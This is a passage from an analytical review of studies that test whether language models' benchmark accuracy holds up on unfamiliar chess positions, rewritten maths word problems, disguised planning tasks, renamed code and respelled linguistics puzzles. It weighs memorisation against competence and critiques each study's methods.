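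Reasoning seems to partly make up for missing familiarity. It cut GPT-5's illegal-move rate from 21% to zero on random-move positions and from 65% to 12.4% on random boards, which is hard to explain as better recall of known positions. The model may still have drawn on small familiar patterns as it reasoned, as human players do when they look ahead.

The study can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to familiarity, because random boards also have fewer pieces, more checks and more immediate tactics than openings do. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary familiarity on its own. They also didn't test human players, so the models' drop can't be compared with a human one. Strong players keep some of their advantage on scrambled boards, but their losses on these 1,500 positions are unknown.

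### Chess960 and networks trained only on chess

Researchers who train their own network know which positions it was trained on. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves in about 528 million positions from online games. The network has the same basic design as a language model but only chooses chess moves. Before training, they removed positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens.

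The network always moved legally in ordinary test positions, and 99.6% of its moves were legal in puzzles of a kind removed from its training data. It also solved almost as many of those puzzles as ordinary ones, 54.7% against 58.8%. On bizarre boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, so its ability to follow the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves.

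Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play Chess960, a variant that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 to reduce the value of memorised openings. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements and otherwise keeps the normal game. A drop in performance is easier to interpret in Chess960 than on random boards because Chess960 is not harder than standard chess on average. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used Stockfish to estimate how difficult the best opening moves are to find, and the standard arrangement ranked near the middle of the 960. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tried a milder change on general language models by swapping pieces in the starting position.

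In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, and its rating relative to the group average fell from +88 to −110. On the chess site Lichess, however, it seemed to lose nothing, with a rating of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people on Lichess also rely on memorised openings and so also play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish calculates its moves the same way in both games. If they are right, the Lichess rating hid a real drop in playing strength, because a rating only measures a player against the available opponents. The same could happen in any test that scores models relative to one another.

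In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) asked how little a model needs to know to do well on chess puzzles. Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. The strongest version found a correct move in 84.6% of 600 positions from beginner-level checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and commentary, scored 27.9%. KinGPT also scored 70.3% to the 53.6% of C1-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, although the two answered different samples of the same types of puzzle.

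Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains how well chess-trained language models do on benchmarks. None of the test positions were in KinGPT's puzzle training set, so the network wasn't simply recalling answers. But it had trained on more than 13 million positions from other puzzles, so it was very familiar with the template. The result is good evidence that a high puzzle score doesn't require broad knowledge of chess. It is weaker evidence about how ChessGPT and C1-4B reached their lower scores, since they may have used a different method and used it badly. Ciancarini and Pareschi make the related point in their review that you can't tell from a strong move whether the player compared alternatives, looked ahead or followed a plan.

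Another version of KinGPT was trained only on positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. It found a correct move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions. Only 28.3% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.5% for a version trained only on puzzles. Tang attributes the difference in legality mainly to the kind of positions each version was trained on. But the puzzle version also had about 240 times as many positions to learn from, so the amount of training could explain much of the gap.

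### Newer models

Newer results suggest rapid progress on unfamiliar but sensible positions since Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. The research group Epoch AI generates puzzles by playing six random moves for each side and letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It then selects positions with a single best move that Stockfish missed. According to Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), none of the benchmark's 100 positions appear anywhere else, and no frontier model scored as high as 40% when it came out in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

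Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. Models averaged 5.4 points less on the players' puzzles than on the full set, so those puzzles were slightly harder. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably falls between the two groups, though with only 20 puzzles each, a player's score could easily be off by 20 points. The benchmark has no matching set of familiar positions, so it can't measure whether models play worse in unfamiliar ones, but a model that could only repeat known positions would do badly on it.

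Whole games are a less precise test because they start with familiar positions and soon reach unfamiliar ones. *LLM Chess* (2025) reports that of more than 50 models, only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues ran over 800 games with 13 models, none of which beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur.

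GPT-6 Astra still struggled when the rules were familiar but the question was not. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave it a position and asked which moves must have led there. The model failed in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. These rates overstate the problem because Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks partly on the basis of earlier failures. The model failed at least one of two attempts on 47 of the 58 tasks in the wider set.

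One task asked for a game of exactly 45 single moves, counting each side's moves separately, that ended in a given position. GPT-6 Astra found a game of 47 and argued that 45 was impossible because a pawn would block a bishop's path, but the bishop can pass before the pawn gets there. Pricope suspects that models have seen few worked explanations of such problems, but did not measure this. Composers also meant these problems to be hard, and without scores from human solvers it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity.

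## Does accuracy survive new wording, names and numbers?

School mathematics gives testers more control over difficulty than chess does, because they can rewrite a word problem and leave the arithmetic almost unchanged. Most testers have started from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. All the problems can be solved with the four basic operations. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on the 1,319 test problems, which had been online with their answers for more than two years.

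### Newly written problems of the same difficulty

To find out how much of models' GSM8K scores came from familiarity with the test, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a second test called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the drafts without seeing the intended answers. The team discarded every draft on which the two answers disagreed, about a third of the 2,108. After an audit, they removed more problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

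The comparison depends on the old and new problems being equally hard, and two checks of this are convincing. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems, compared with 4.4 new ones in the same time, so the new set may be slightly easier. A third check, on models older than GSM8K, is less useful because GPT-2 got fewer than 1% of either set right.

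The table gives accuracy for some of the models and the drop under two prompts. The main prompt contained worked examples from GSM8K, and the other used different examples and a different phrase to introduce the answer.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (a mathematics version of Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
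| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Several small models clearly did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did hardly any worse. Changing the prompt alone could change the size of a drop by three or four points, so a single drop of that size is weak evidence of a real decline.

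Phi-2 still solved half of the problems it could not have seen, so it had some competence as well as some familiarity. If we use accuracy on the new problems as *c* in the formula *f* + (1 − *f*)*c*, we can roughly estimate *f*, the share of the old test that a model had memorised. This share would be about 12% for Phi-2 and 29% for Math-Shepherd, although their drops are almost the same. Memorisation adds little to the score of a model that could solve most of the problems anyway, so GPT-4o could have memorised a quarter of the old ones and gained less than two points. Its tiny drop is therefore good evidence that it could do school mathematics, but only weak evidence that it hadn't memorised any of the test.

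Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar view. Mistral Large was the only model in the Mistral family that showed no sign of a drop, and they doubt that its developer kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it on synthetic solutions, which may have exposed it to the templates behind the problems but not to the problems themselves.

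### Fresh names and numbers

A drop in accuracy on newly written problems doesn't show which feature of the old ones a model relied on. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates, which let them measure the effects of names and numbers separately. They replaced names, objects and quantities with variables and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 problems each.

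When only names changed, the 25 models scored close to their results on the originals. New numbers lowered scores further and made them vary more from one test to the next. One would expect this if the models had memorized some answers. Harder arithmetic probably explains little of the difference. Three-digit answers were somewhat more common in the new versions, but the two models the team checked added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

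When both names and numbers were changed, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 87% on the 100 original questions to 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7% and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Critics dispute whether differences of this size are statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that they are not under the critics' assumptions.

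Mirzadeh and colleagues got much larger drops in accuracy by adding a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original problems to 18% on the altered ones, and o1-preview's fell from 96% to 77.4%. The researchers conclude that the models match patterns and do not reason formally.

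The kiwi mistake looks like a habit from exercises in which every number matters, but other items are less clear. One asks how much more a batch of loaves costs than a batch of muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Someone could reasonably assume the donation was meant to affect the answer, because there is no other reason to mention it.

### The same calculation in a new story

Unlike a template, which changes only the names and numbers, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the problem is about and keeps the numbers and the calculation. In the example given to the models that wrote the variants, Susan bakes 100 cookies for 6 nephews and her husband eats 4. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for 6 cousins and finds 4 of them spoiled, and the answer is still 16.

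They began with the 100 original questions used in GSM-Symbolic and generated ten variants of each in two ways. In one, a language model was given only the worked answer and had to write a question to fit it. In the other, it was given the question and had to change the core facts but not the numbers. A program removed variants whose numbers didn't match. GPT-4o then judged whether the old answer was still correct, and another program removed variants that shared too many words with the original or with each other.

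Finally, people read every remaining variant to check that it made sense and kept the original's numbers and answer. (The paper's main text gives two reviewers per variant and the appendix three.) They rejected about 4%, which left 685. Variants that keep every relation in the calculation are logically equivalent to the originals, so a solver relying only on competence should do equally well on both.

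The team tested 12 models in 14 settings, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each ran with both minimal and medium reasoning. Each model answered every item at least five times. The team averaged the results across each original problem's variants before averaging across problems, so that problems with more variants didn't count more.

They also wrote paraphrases and rebuilt two existing sets of variants, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, with new stories. GSM-Plus is a 2024 benchmark that alters GSM8K problems, for example by changing the numbers or operations or by adding irrelevant sentences. Every drop in the table is relative to the GSM8K originals.

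| Change | Average drop, 14 settings | GPT-5, medium | GPT-5.1, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.17 | 0.07 | 2.26 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.36 | 1.28 | 5.20 |
| Mixed changes (GSM-Plus) | 5.37 | 3.83 | 6.50 |
| New story | 4.02 | 2.59 | 4.47 |
| New story on GSM-Symbolic | 8.28 | 7.60 | 11.80 |
| New story on GSM-Plus | 13.53 | 9.09 | 18.40 |

Paraphrasing reduced the models' accuracy very little, and the loss was not statistically significant in any setting. New stories reduced it more. The last two rows combine changes, so GPT-5's 9.09-point loss on new stories built on GSM-Plus is not due to the new stories alone. GPT-5 lost 3.83 points on GSM-Plus without them.

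### How the strictness filter changes the drop

Singh and colleagues also filtered the variants in the three rows with new stories, but not those in the other rows. To remove variants that were too easy, they gave each one to three models that took no part in the final test: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. If all three solved a variant, it stayed in the set only if its similarity to the original, measured by shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, fell within a certain band. The table above uses the medium setting, where the band is 0.4 to 0.6. The strictest setting removes every variant that all three models solved.

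| Filter | New story: variants, average drop | New story on GSM-Symbolic | New story on GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685, 2.29 | 2,525, 4.02 | 1,436, 5.04 |
| Medium | 300, 4.02 | 1,150, 8.28 | 637, 13.53 |
| Strictest | 111, 12.00 | 391, 26.24 | 279, 27.68 |

The filter accounts for most of the difference between the rows. The strictest setting leaves the 111 variants that at least one of the older, held-out models failed to solve, and these make up 37% of the medium set. If the other 63% caused no drop at all, the medium set would show a drop of about 37% of 12 points, or 4.4, which is close to the reported 4.02. The same calculation gives 8.9 points for GSM-Symbolic and 12.1 for GSM-Plus, against reported drops of 8.28 and 13.53. Nearly all the loss seems to come from the minority of variants that at least one older model also failed to solve.

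Without the filter, accuracy drops by an average of 5.04 points on GSM-Plus with new stories and 5.37 on GSM-Plus alone, so the new stories did not make those problems harder on average. GPT-5 at medium effort lost 1.42 points on the original problems with new stories before filtering, which could easily be chance, and 3.45 on GSM-Plus with new stories.

Selecting hard items is reasonable for a demanding test. It is a problem when those items are compared with originals that were not selected the same way, because some variants are hard for reasons unrelated to familiarity. A fairer comparison would filter the paraphrases the same way, using the same three models. In the unfiltered results, which are a better guide to the effect of a new story, accuracy falls by about two points on average.

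### Faulty items and remembered answers

Some variants are hard because they are badly written. Singh and colleagues discuss a problem in which Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys 4 crackers at 25 cents each and some pretzels at $1 each, and leaves with $11, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In a variant that models often got wrong, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices, bought 4 of the cheaper kind and had 1% of her money left as change. The paper attributes the difficulty to the percentage. But if Priya really spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 of the more expensive baskets, and a model that took the sentence literally would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

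They found faults in GSM-Symbolic too. In one item a man catches 6 cod, but the problem gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last, so three are missing. A variant can also be easier than its original. One original asks for Watson's pay for April without saying whether the month is four weeks or 30 days, and a variant specifies four weeks. Such cases can make the measured drop in accuracy too large or too small, and in a comparison of 100 originals, a few are enough to move the result by a point or two.

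Llama 4 Maverick's response to one faulty variant is hard to explain unless the model remembered the original solution. The original problem mixes a grape drink with a peach drink that is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres of water. The variant mistakenly makes the peach drink 60% water, so the answer should be 13.4. The model's response instead took two-thirds of the peach drink to be water, a proportion that appears only in the original, and gave 14 after the marker that GSM8K uses for final answers. It then rambled through ten more steps and ended on 14 again. The human reviewers rejected the variant, so it isn't in the published scores.

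If memory causes the drops, they should be larger on benchmarks that have been public for longer. Singh and colleagues rewrote items from three benchmarks outside mathematics and tested two models on them. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on a 2022 set of timetable puzzles, hardly changed on a 2024 logic benchmark and rose by about 3 points on a set from November 2025. This order fits the prediction, but it comes from only three benchmarks, and their example of a rewritten timetable puzzle contains an error. The puzzle asks when a restaurant serves happy hour and dinner. The right answer is 2pm to 10pm, but the answer marked as correct is 2pm to 8pm.

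### Harder problems

School arithmetic is now easy for leading models, so a drop in accuracy on it may not predict what happens on harder material. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their problems to find out. In one problem, the per-minute price of a phone call falls after ten minutes. A longer version adds a second price cut, and the longest also adds a discount on large bills.

| Model | Standard length | One clause more | Two clauses more |
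|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Most models' accuracy fell by more with each added clause, which "GSM-Symbolic" took as a sign of pattern matching. However, a competent solver would also make more mistakes on longer problems, and an extra clause can add more than one step. o1-preview's accuracy did not fall as the problems grew, which is more telling because a model that could only follow familiar templates should have done worse.

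For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, and wrote two altered versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one. On the hard versions, o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Part of the drop is probably due to models using the familiar method where it no longer works. The hard versions can also require a more difficult method than the originals, so these drops are not directly comparable with the ones on school problems.

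### Have drops become smaller?

GSM-Symbolic allows the closest comparison over time, because the 2024 and 2026 studies used it with the same 100 original problems. The median drop was 5.9 points across the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested in 2024, and 2.3 points across the 14 settings in the 2026 study. The earlier study gave models eight worked examples and the later one gave none, but Singh and colleagues found that this difference changed scores by less than a point.

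Most of the improvement comes from the choice of models, since the 2024 group was largely small open ones. Among OpenAI's models, the average loss rose from 1.3 points for the four tested in 2024 to 2.6 for the seven settings tested in 2026. GPT-5.1 at medium effort did worse than GPT-5 on every kind of change. Reasoning models lost only slightly less than the others on most of the variants, and slightly more on new stories built on GSM-Symbolic.

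Small models have lost much more accuracy than large ones. Since 2024, the strongest models have lost between zero and about five points on new names and numbers. Scores on the originals were already so close to 100% that there was little room for a trend in either direction. The newest model in the 2026 study, GPT-5.1, is several versions behind OpenAI's current ones.

### Average accuracy and consistency

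A model's accuracy averaged over many items and attempts can stay high even if it regularly fails some version of a question that it can answer. Consistency is stricter because it requires the model to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity’s First Exam*, testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has a first question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

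The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably.

Random mistakes alone can produce a gap like this, without any special sensitivity to wording. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A tester has to look at where the mistakes fall to tell random ones from sensitivity to a particular version.

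Suppose one model always fails the same one of a question's four variations and always solves the other three, while a second model fails each variation at random a quarter of the time. Both average 75% accuracy. Over four attempts at each variation, the first model gets three of them right every time, while the second has only a 32% chance of getting any given variation right all four times. Repeating each variation unchanged therefore shows whether a model has trouble with one form of the question or is unreliable on all of them. A score that combines repeats with variations hides this difference.

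Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. This selection lowers scores, as the strictness filter does. Because the questions are new, there are no familiar originals to compare them with, so the results measure reliability on fresh, easy questions and not the effect of familiarity. The results also don't transfer directly to word problems, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped far less than with text.

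Averages can also be misleading in the GSM-SEM results. When the story changed, some answers went from right to wrong and others went from wrong to right. If a new story causes a model to miss five problems in a hundred that it had solved and to solve three that it had missed, its accuracy drops by only two points, although the story affected its results on eight problems.

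## Does accuracy survive when familiar words are replaced by meaningless ones?

A problem rewritten with a new story still uses familiar words. Replacing those words with meaningless ones, as in the problem about florps and wugs, removes their associations but keeps every relation between them. This is the cleanest kind of logically equivalent change, because a solver that follows the stated rules only has to keep track of which symbol is which.

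### Stacking blocks in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard planning task in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. The solver gets a starting arrangement and a goal, and must list the moves that lead from one to the other.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld in a misleading vocabulary. The table translates a problem that appears in both versions in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The red, blue, orange and yellow blocks become objects a, b, c and d.

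| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | b craves c |
| | Red, orange and yellow are on the table | planet a, planet c, planet d |
| | Nothing is on red, blue or yellow | province a, province b, province d |
| | The hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b |
| Move 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Move 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
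| Move 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Move 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The disguised prompt states every rule. Attacking an object, for example, requires its province, its planet and harmony to be true. Afterwards all three are false and "pain" is true, which means that the hand is holding the object. The plain prompt leaves some rules to common sense, such as that a block is on the table after the hand puts it down there.

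According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced disguised tasks to an international planning competition in 1998 to check that planning programs worked in any domain. These programs don't use the meanings of words. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in the usual test set with either familiar or meaningless words, as a purely competent solver should. It took about a quarter of a second per problem.

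### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems in plain words, one in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading words, and none when random strings replaced the words. A different prompt raised the last two results slightly, to 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the benchmark and later added these results, concludes that the model's success in plain words probably came from pattern matching.

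Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the dictionary. With it, a model that can plan in plain words and can translate should do about as well as it did without the disguise, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a more obvious failure by a model trained for planning but not on the disguised task. None of its plans were valid, and it tended to list ordinary Blocksworld moves instead of using the new vocabulary.

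As of September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% in plain words, 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that its accuracy fell from 94% to 52% in a second planning domain. Without familiar words, o1-preview could still do some planning, but much less reliably.

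Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, then made a copy of each task with every name replaced by a random string. The table includes models they added in 2026.

| Solver | Solved in plain words (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Drop in points |
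|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition-winning planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by almost the same amount, but this was GPT-4.1's entire score and only about an eighth of Gemini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many disguised tasks as the best conventional planner, so it is hard to argue that language models plan only by matching familiar words.

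A disguise leaves the structure of a task intact, though, and a model may still recognise the task from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified the task behind the random strings, for example recognising Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. The net number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had protected its score, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. Gemini had only one attempt per task, so small differences between domains mean little, and in one recognised domain it solved four more tasks in disguise than in plain words.

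Recognising a task can also prompt a model to use a general method. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. This well-known strategy was probably in the model's training data, but it works for any Blocksworld problem, so using it is a form of competence.

### Lost meaning or harder bookkeeping?

A solver has to look up each meaningless symbol and copy it exactly, which could lower accuracy even if the solver had never relied on familiar words. o1-preview took longer on disguised problems, averaging 40 seconds for a plain problem, 83 for a Mystery Blocksworld problem and 111 for one with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on disguised tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

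In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the words in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 with no words renamed, 25 with a quarter renamed, then 19, 15 and 16 as the share rose to all of them. With so few problems, only the overall decline is meaningful. They attribute the whole decline to the words becoming harder for the model to interpret, but some of the additional errors were malformed moves, which can be copying slips in an otherwise sound plan.

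Comparing different kinds of renaming can separate the effect of lost meaning from the effect of names being harder to track. Names such as *var1* and *var2* carry almost no meaning but are easy to tell apart, while long strings of near-identical characters are equally meaningless and much harder to track. Any difference in accuracy between them must come from something other than lost meaning.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on computer code, which behaves the same whatever its variables are called. Four models had to predict the output of programs from the benchmarks ClassEval (37 programs) and LiveCodeBench (96). The table shows the average of the four models' published accuracy.

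| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Simple placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Unrelated terms, such as medical words | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |

Simple placeholders lowered scores by 3.7 points on ClassEval and 6.9 on LiveCodeBench. Look-alike strings lowered them by a further 5.6 and 7.2 points, so more than half of the drop with these strings seems to come from their being hard to track. A tester who used only look-alike strings would have greatly overestimated how much the models depended on meaning.

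Le and colleagues suspect that names also serve as cues for remembered answers. When they gave the programs new inputs, GPT-4o still predicted the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs when the names were original, five when they were look-alike strings and two when they were misleading. This is good evidence of some recall, but recall probably explains little of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names reduced recall the most, yet GPT-4o's accuracy with them was 82.3%, almost the same as the 82.9% with the original names.

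GPT-4o's score for summarising what ClassEval programs were for also fell, from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, when the names in the code were removed. This is a different kind of loss, because the names contain part of the answer. Without them, a program for the game Minesweeper is just code that updates numbers in a grid. Removing the names is therefore not a logically equivalent change for this task, and a competent programmer might do worse too.

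A newer study of code found much smaller effects in strong models. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short programs into Python after disguising them in five ways, two of which replaced names. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, while a weaker Qwen model's fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. For Java programs, accuracy across all seven models was 58.2% with names like *v0* and *v1* and 56.6% with random strings. Distinct random strings therefore seem to add little difficulty when a model only has to carry names through a short program.

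The small drops in accuracy are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. The programs came from HumanEval, a public benchmark whose Python solutions may well have been in the models' training data, and the prompts specified a function name for the translation. A model could therefore have recognised the problem and recalled a solution instead of translating the program.

### Linguistics puzzles in scrambled spelling

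In a linguistics olympiad, competitors see a few sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and work out its rules well enough to translate new ones. A model may already know the language, which would give it an advantage. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes this advantage by changing the spelling. It takes 82 problems from the United Kingdom's competition and creates up to six respelled versions of each.

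Shuffling the alphabet at random could destroy the patterns needed to solve a puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A solver can find this rule because each form of the ending follows a particular pair of vowels, so a scrambling may exchange one pair for another but must not split them. Experts wrote such rules by hand for each puzzle. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the scrambled puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solutions.

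The best scores fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. Some of the loss clearly comes from models being less able to use what they already knew of the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly but only 2% of the respelled ones. It could translate a sentence into Welsh, for instance, because it knew Welsh. The drops were especially large for widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Italian.

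Accuracy fell by similar amounts on five puzzles that had not yet appeared online, so the models can't only have been reproducing published answers. Familiarity with a language such as Welsh is a real and useful ability, but it lets a model skip the reasoning that the puzzle is supposed to measure.

Scrambled spelling might also divide words into awkward tokens. Khouja and colleagues checked this by making one model read the puzzles letter by letter, which didn't improve its score on the respelled versions. The check is not very informative, because the model was already solving only about 5% of them. People also did slightly worse on respelled puzzles, which suggests that strange spelling itself makes the puzzles a little harder.

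The six scramblings of a puzzle all hide the language and keep the same solution, so a consistent difference in scores between them must come from the particular spellings. GPT-5 averaged 48% on the respelled puzzles, but 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question on which it did worst. Models scored higher on a few scramblings than on the original puzzles.

Random mistakes probably account for some of this spread. Giving the model the same scrambling several times would show how much, as with the variations of a question in *Humanity's First Exam*. These repeats would not show how much of the average drop comes from lost knowledge of the language, because every scrambling makes that knowledge unavailable.

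### Real articles with fictitious names

Evaluations can also replace familiar names with ones that look ordinary but refer to nothing. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. Because the numbers also change, the new versions are not strictly equivalent to the originals, but the steps needed to answer are the same.

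The questions fall into groups according to what the replacement does to the answer. On reasoning questions whose answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse, by between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. On reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. (A third group of questions had no answer in the text, and there the results were mixed.)

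Both groups of questions refer to the same fictitious articles, so if unfamiliar names made the text harder to read in general, accuracy should have fallen in both. Across the nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points where the answer changed and 2.1 points where it didn't. General reading difficulty therefore probably accounts for less than a third of the larger drop, though this assumes that the two groups depend equally on the replaced names, which may not be true. Harder arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the rest, since most models lost the most on questions that involved neither calculation nor dates.

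All nine models also lost accuracy, six of them significantly, when they only had to find a changed answer stated in the text. The benefit of familiar material therefore isn't limited to reasoning.

When models got a changed question wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer (in 1.0% to 3.2% of errors on reasoning questions). Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the failures. That is fair for errors on the fictitious articles, but recall could still have raised scores on the real ones. A model may recall the right answer to a question about the Apollo programme, or use recalled facts to check its work. It can't do either for an invented programme, so it may make an ordinary mistake.

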